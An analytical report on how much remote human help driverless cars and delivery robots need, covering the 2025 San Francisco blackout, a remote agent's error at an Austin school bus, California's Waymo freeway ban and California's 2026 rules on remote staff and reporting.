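If each site's need for human help halves every six months and the number of sites doubles every year, the average site ends up needing a third as much help as a new one. At that point the ratio of robots to operators stops improving, even though each site still needs less help over time, and total human work doubles every year along with the fleet.

This assumes each new site starts from the same point. If lessons from the old sites transfer, later sites need less help at first and the total can fall. If some calls for help never stop, such as those about police directing traffic by hand, the total will eventually grow with the fleet even when expansion is slow. We can't tell from the published figures which case applies, because no company reports interventions separately for old and new sites.

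Baemin's robots now hand over groceries on the ground floor, but the company wants them to enter apartment buildings, take lifts and deliver to individual doors. In an interview for *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics laboratory, said that the robots can already use lifts and building entrances. Kim said that arranging this in actual buildings is harder, because construction firms must cooperate and residents may face costs. Kim expects the business to become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots across the country. At one operator for every 20 robots, that fleet would need 100 to 150 operators on duty, compared with about one today.

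## Incident reports and the rules on remote staff

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct a failure of remote help step by step, so incident reports provide some of the detail that average staffing figures lack. Three recent cases all involve Waymo. In San Francisco, too many cars requested help at once; in Austin, an agent gave a wrong answer; and near Burlingame, cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway.

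### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that a car may also send a remote agent a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the concentrated requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

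Waymo did not state how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a confirmation, so the figure doesn't show how well the cars performed without human help. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which together lasted at least 53 hours. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars may have been smaller because one car can stop several times.

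SFCTA summarised the city's findings after a hearing in March 2026. Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to the Assembly paper, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive the location of a car that was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

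Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its hotline for first responders. Both the cars' requests and calls to the hotline were therefore delayed when fire crews most needed to reach someone.

The number of requests alone doesn't explain the backlog. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation from an agent, the work would have totaled about 58 hours, or 50 minutes for each of the 70 agents Waymo reported on duty two months later. Either the requests arrived within a very short time, or many took much longer than usual to resolve.

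Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the outage might have cut the wireless link, the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account confirms a backlog but doesn't rule out the other two as contributing causes. Smith also points out that when robotaxis block one another, somebody may have to free particular cars first. An agent who treats each request separately could spend time on a car that has nowhere to go. Waymo has since set up a system for prioritizing problems, according to SFCTA.

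Waymo's main fix reduces the number of confirmation requests. The company had introduced them as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages. It now sends the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent the same backlog, although agents will have fewer chances to catch a mistake at those junctions. It will help less in an emergency where cars request help for other reasons. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that thousands of robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake.

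Outsiders can't check whether Waymo now has enough staff for such an event. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators the company had relative to its fleet, or when it would add capacity. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published its worldwide count of agents, but that figure was an average for ordinary operation.

The blackout also exposed a weakness in the usual idea of a safe fallback. *Express Terms* (2026), draft rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a junction with its hazard lights on may meet this definition and still block an ambulance. Smith wants the engineering standard SAE J3016 to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. By Smith's reasoning,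 a car arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, instead of Level 4, which does not, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo with nobody inside was coming the other way. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

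1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it.
3. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The weather was clear and the road was dry, so conditions don't explain the mistake. When the NTSB released this account in March 2026, it was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. It also didn't explain what the agent saw or why the agent answered "No". The agent may have seen traffic flowing past the bus and concluded that the signals were off.

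The Waymo had behaved correctly until it received the answer. If it had waited, it would not have passed the bus illegally, so in this case the human help made the outcome worse. The Waymo did no worse than the people driving the other five vehicles that broke the law that morning, but the NTSB did not count the drivers who stopped, so nobody can calculate a violation rate from this.

A vehicle's own check on remote advice is of little use when the advice concerns the very thing the vehicle is unsure of, as in this case. A better safeguard might account for how much worse one mistake is than the other. If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits a little longer for a bus that has finished loading, but after a wrong "No" it may drive at a child crossing the road. The software could require a second agent to confirm a "No" before the car moves. This would double the human work for each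 "No", and it would help less if both agents were looking at the same unclear image.

The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so a rule requiring remote staff to be in the United States would not have prevented this error. It is also unclear whether better driving software would have prevented it, unless the software had removed the need for remote help. In October 2025, federal regulators opened an inquiry into Waymos passing school buses, and in December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The agent's error happened the following January, and two days later another Waymo was involved in an incident with a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB does not state whether the car in the agent's case had the new software.

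### The freeway order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

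Construction zones were a known problem. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, issued a recall and gradually restored the service from late July. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV told reporters that the cars had continued to enter zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

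The DMV's stated reasons don't cover remote assistance, so they don't show whether any of the cars asked for help. The cars may have failed to recognise the closure and driven in without a request. They may also have asked and received a wrong answer, as in Austin, or continued before anyone replied. More agents would help only if the cars continued before getting a reply. If the cars never asked, Waymo would have to improve the software's driving or its ability to detect when it needs help. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared cause, but this could be anything from the software to a map error.

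Waymo's crash record looks very different from the order. In Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, the company gives these comparisons with human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
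| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93% lower |

Waymo also stressed that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter reports that the company called them largely isolated. The record and the order can both be sound, because the record is an average over many kinds of road and ends before the November incidents. Freeway construction sites make up a small part of all driving, so a weakness there could hardly change that average before somebody was hurt. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier.

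Under the DMV's draft rules, an "imminent hazard" exists if severe injury is substantially likely unless the department restricts operations before it can finish investigating. This test doesn't require a crash, so the DMV can act on a few near misses, though it will then have weaker evidence that the danger is substantial. In the statements that reporters quoted, neither the DMV nor Waymo said how many closures the cars had passed correctly.

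The order stays in force until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it again needs at least one person per car on those roads.

### The limits of incident reports

A case like the Austin error proves that a remote agent can turn a correct stop into a violation, and the NTSB's account shows how. A single case doesn't show how often this happens or how many violations agents prevented.

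Suppose driverless cars request help from remote agents at 1,000 school buses, and without that help they would illegally pass 50 of them. The agents prevent 45 of these violations but wrongly clear two other cars that would have waited. That leaves seven violations instead of 50. An investigator would find a wrong answer behind all seven, while the 45 successes would not appear in any public record. With different numbers, the agents could do more harm than good. To show whether its agents help overall, a company would have to publish the number of requests, the share of wrong answers, and an estimate of what the cars would have done alone, perhaps from replaying the scenes in simulation.

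The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. The Austin bus had cameras that film passing vehicles, and a driver filmed the encounter with the Highway Patrol. An equally dangerous mistake on an empty road might have gone unnoticed. In a 2023 letter quoted in the California State Assembly paper, San Francisco officials assumed that reports of stalled robotaxis covered only a fraction of the stops. Most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people are about, and many witnesses would not think to call 911.

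Crash statistics avoid some of this bias because companies must report crashes. But Waymo's record covers the cars and their remote staff together, as the supervised runs in the Sirius experiments did for the robot and its operator. The low crash rates are good evidence about the whole service, but they don't show how much the cars depend on people.

### California's rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, covering both remote assistants and remote drivers. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency aligned its definitions of the two jobs with SAE J3016 after comments from the industry. The requirements for remote drivers are much stricter. An employee who makes a stopped car creep forward by remote control would probably count as a remote driver, even if the company calls the job assistance.

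These are the main requirements in the California DMV's sections on remote staff for test fleets. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* extends them to commercial fleets.

| | Remote assistants | Remote drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number on duty | Company describes how it decides; no minimum | Company describes how it assigns people; no minimum |
| Time to answer a vehicle | No limit | No limit |
| Network delay | No limit | No limit |
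| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |
| Licence | Valid driving licence | Licence held for three years, plus a state permit |
| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Fatigue | No requirement | Company describes how it assesses and reduces the risk |

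Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also keep to the legal limits on driving hours. According to the Assembly paper, other remote drivers have no such limit, although taxi drivers may drive for at most 12 hours in 24 before taking a long break.

The staffing requirement does little to ensure that a company will have enough remote assistants during another blackout. A company has to describe how it decides the number of assistants available at a given time, but the rule sets no standard for that decision. A company could plan for its busiest ordinary Saturday, describe the calculation accurately and still have far too few people in a blackout. The description does at least let the DMV question the plan beforehand.

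Certification for each type of request comes closer to addressing the Austin problem, because a company would have to train and assess an agent before assigning them questions about school buses. The NTSB does not state what training the Michigan agent had, so it is unclear whether this requirement would have made a difference.

The sections on remote staff do not restrict where the staff work. Both jobs require a driving licence, but the DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign ones, so a company can advise cars in Los Angeles from the Philippines, as Waymo does for part of its fleet. The rules also set no limit on network delay, so the company decides whether the connection is good enough, even for remote driving.

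California sets a response time for calls from emergency workers, but not for requests from vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, staff who are familiar with the vehicle's situation have had to answer the dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Under that rule, the 53-minute hold during the blackout would have been a violation. The same rules, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let local officials order driverless vehicles out of an emergency area and give the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. However, that direction may not move cars that are stuck waiting for remote help.

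### What companies must report

California used to require companies to report every disengagement during testing, which is when a test driver or the company switched off the automated driving because of a failure or for safety. These reports were one of the few public measures of how often people intervened, although they never covered commercial service. The state's DMV dropped them because they included routine and precautionary interventions and, in its view, gave little insight into safety. That reasoning has some merit, since a cautious company could look worse than a reckless one. But the change makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether cars in testing need less human help from year to year.

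The new reports instead cover crashes, miles driven and vehicle immobilisations. For test vehicles, they also cover hard braking and system failures in which a test driver took over. A vehicle is immobilised if it stops in a live lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked emergency workers, and whether several of its vehicles were stuck at the same time. The DMV can use the reported mileage to calculate immobilisations per mile for both testing and commercial fleets.

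That rate will leave out most remote assistance. If a car blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on when an agent answers, the stop does not count as an immobilisation. Of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout, perhaps only the 63 or so that ended with a retrieval would count. A company could therefore report very few immobilisations while its staff answered thousands of requests a day.

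If the Austin error happened again in California, it would not appear in these reports either, because the car neither crashed nor got stuck. A police officer who saw it could send the company a notice of noncompliance, a kind of traffic ticket. Officers could issue these from 1 July 2026, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The notices carry no set penalty, according to the Assembly paper. It is also unclear how the DMV would find out if a company failed to pass one on.

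The rules give the DMV more ways to respond once it knows of a problem. Before April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise robotaxis were blocking streets and emergency crews in San Francisco in 2023, it had to work out a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet with the company. It can now limit the number of vehicles, or the types of road, hours or weather in which they operate, and it can require a person in the vehicle. The freeway order is one such restriction. It let Waymo continue on surface streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week.

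### Rules in other places

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require a technical supervisor for driverless vehicles, a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The job resembles remote assistance because the vehicle still does the driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a company, the licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

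Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though it does not apply directly to road vehicles, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle approval rules. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine. This last provision would suit remote assistance well, since participants in Bogg and Birrell's study mostly followed the vehicle's message.

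China took the most direct approach to staffing by requiring roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule it has since loosened. A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check and guarantees spare staff for an emergency, but it is expensive. Under the original rule, the 3,000 vehicles Waymo had in February 2026 would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, however rarely the cars needed help. California lets staffing fall as the cars improve, but it relies on each company to work out how many people it will need in the worst case.
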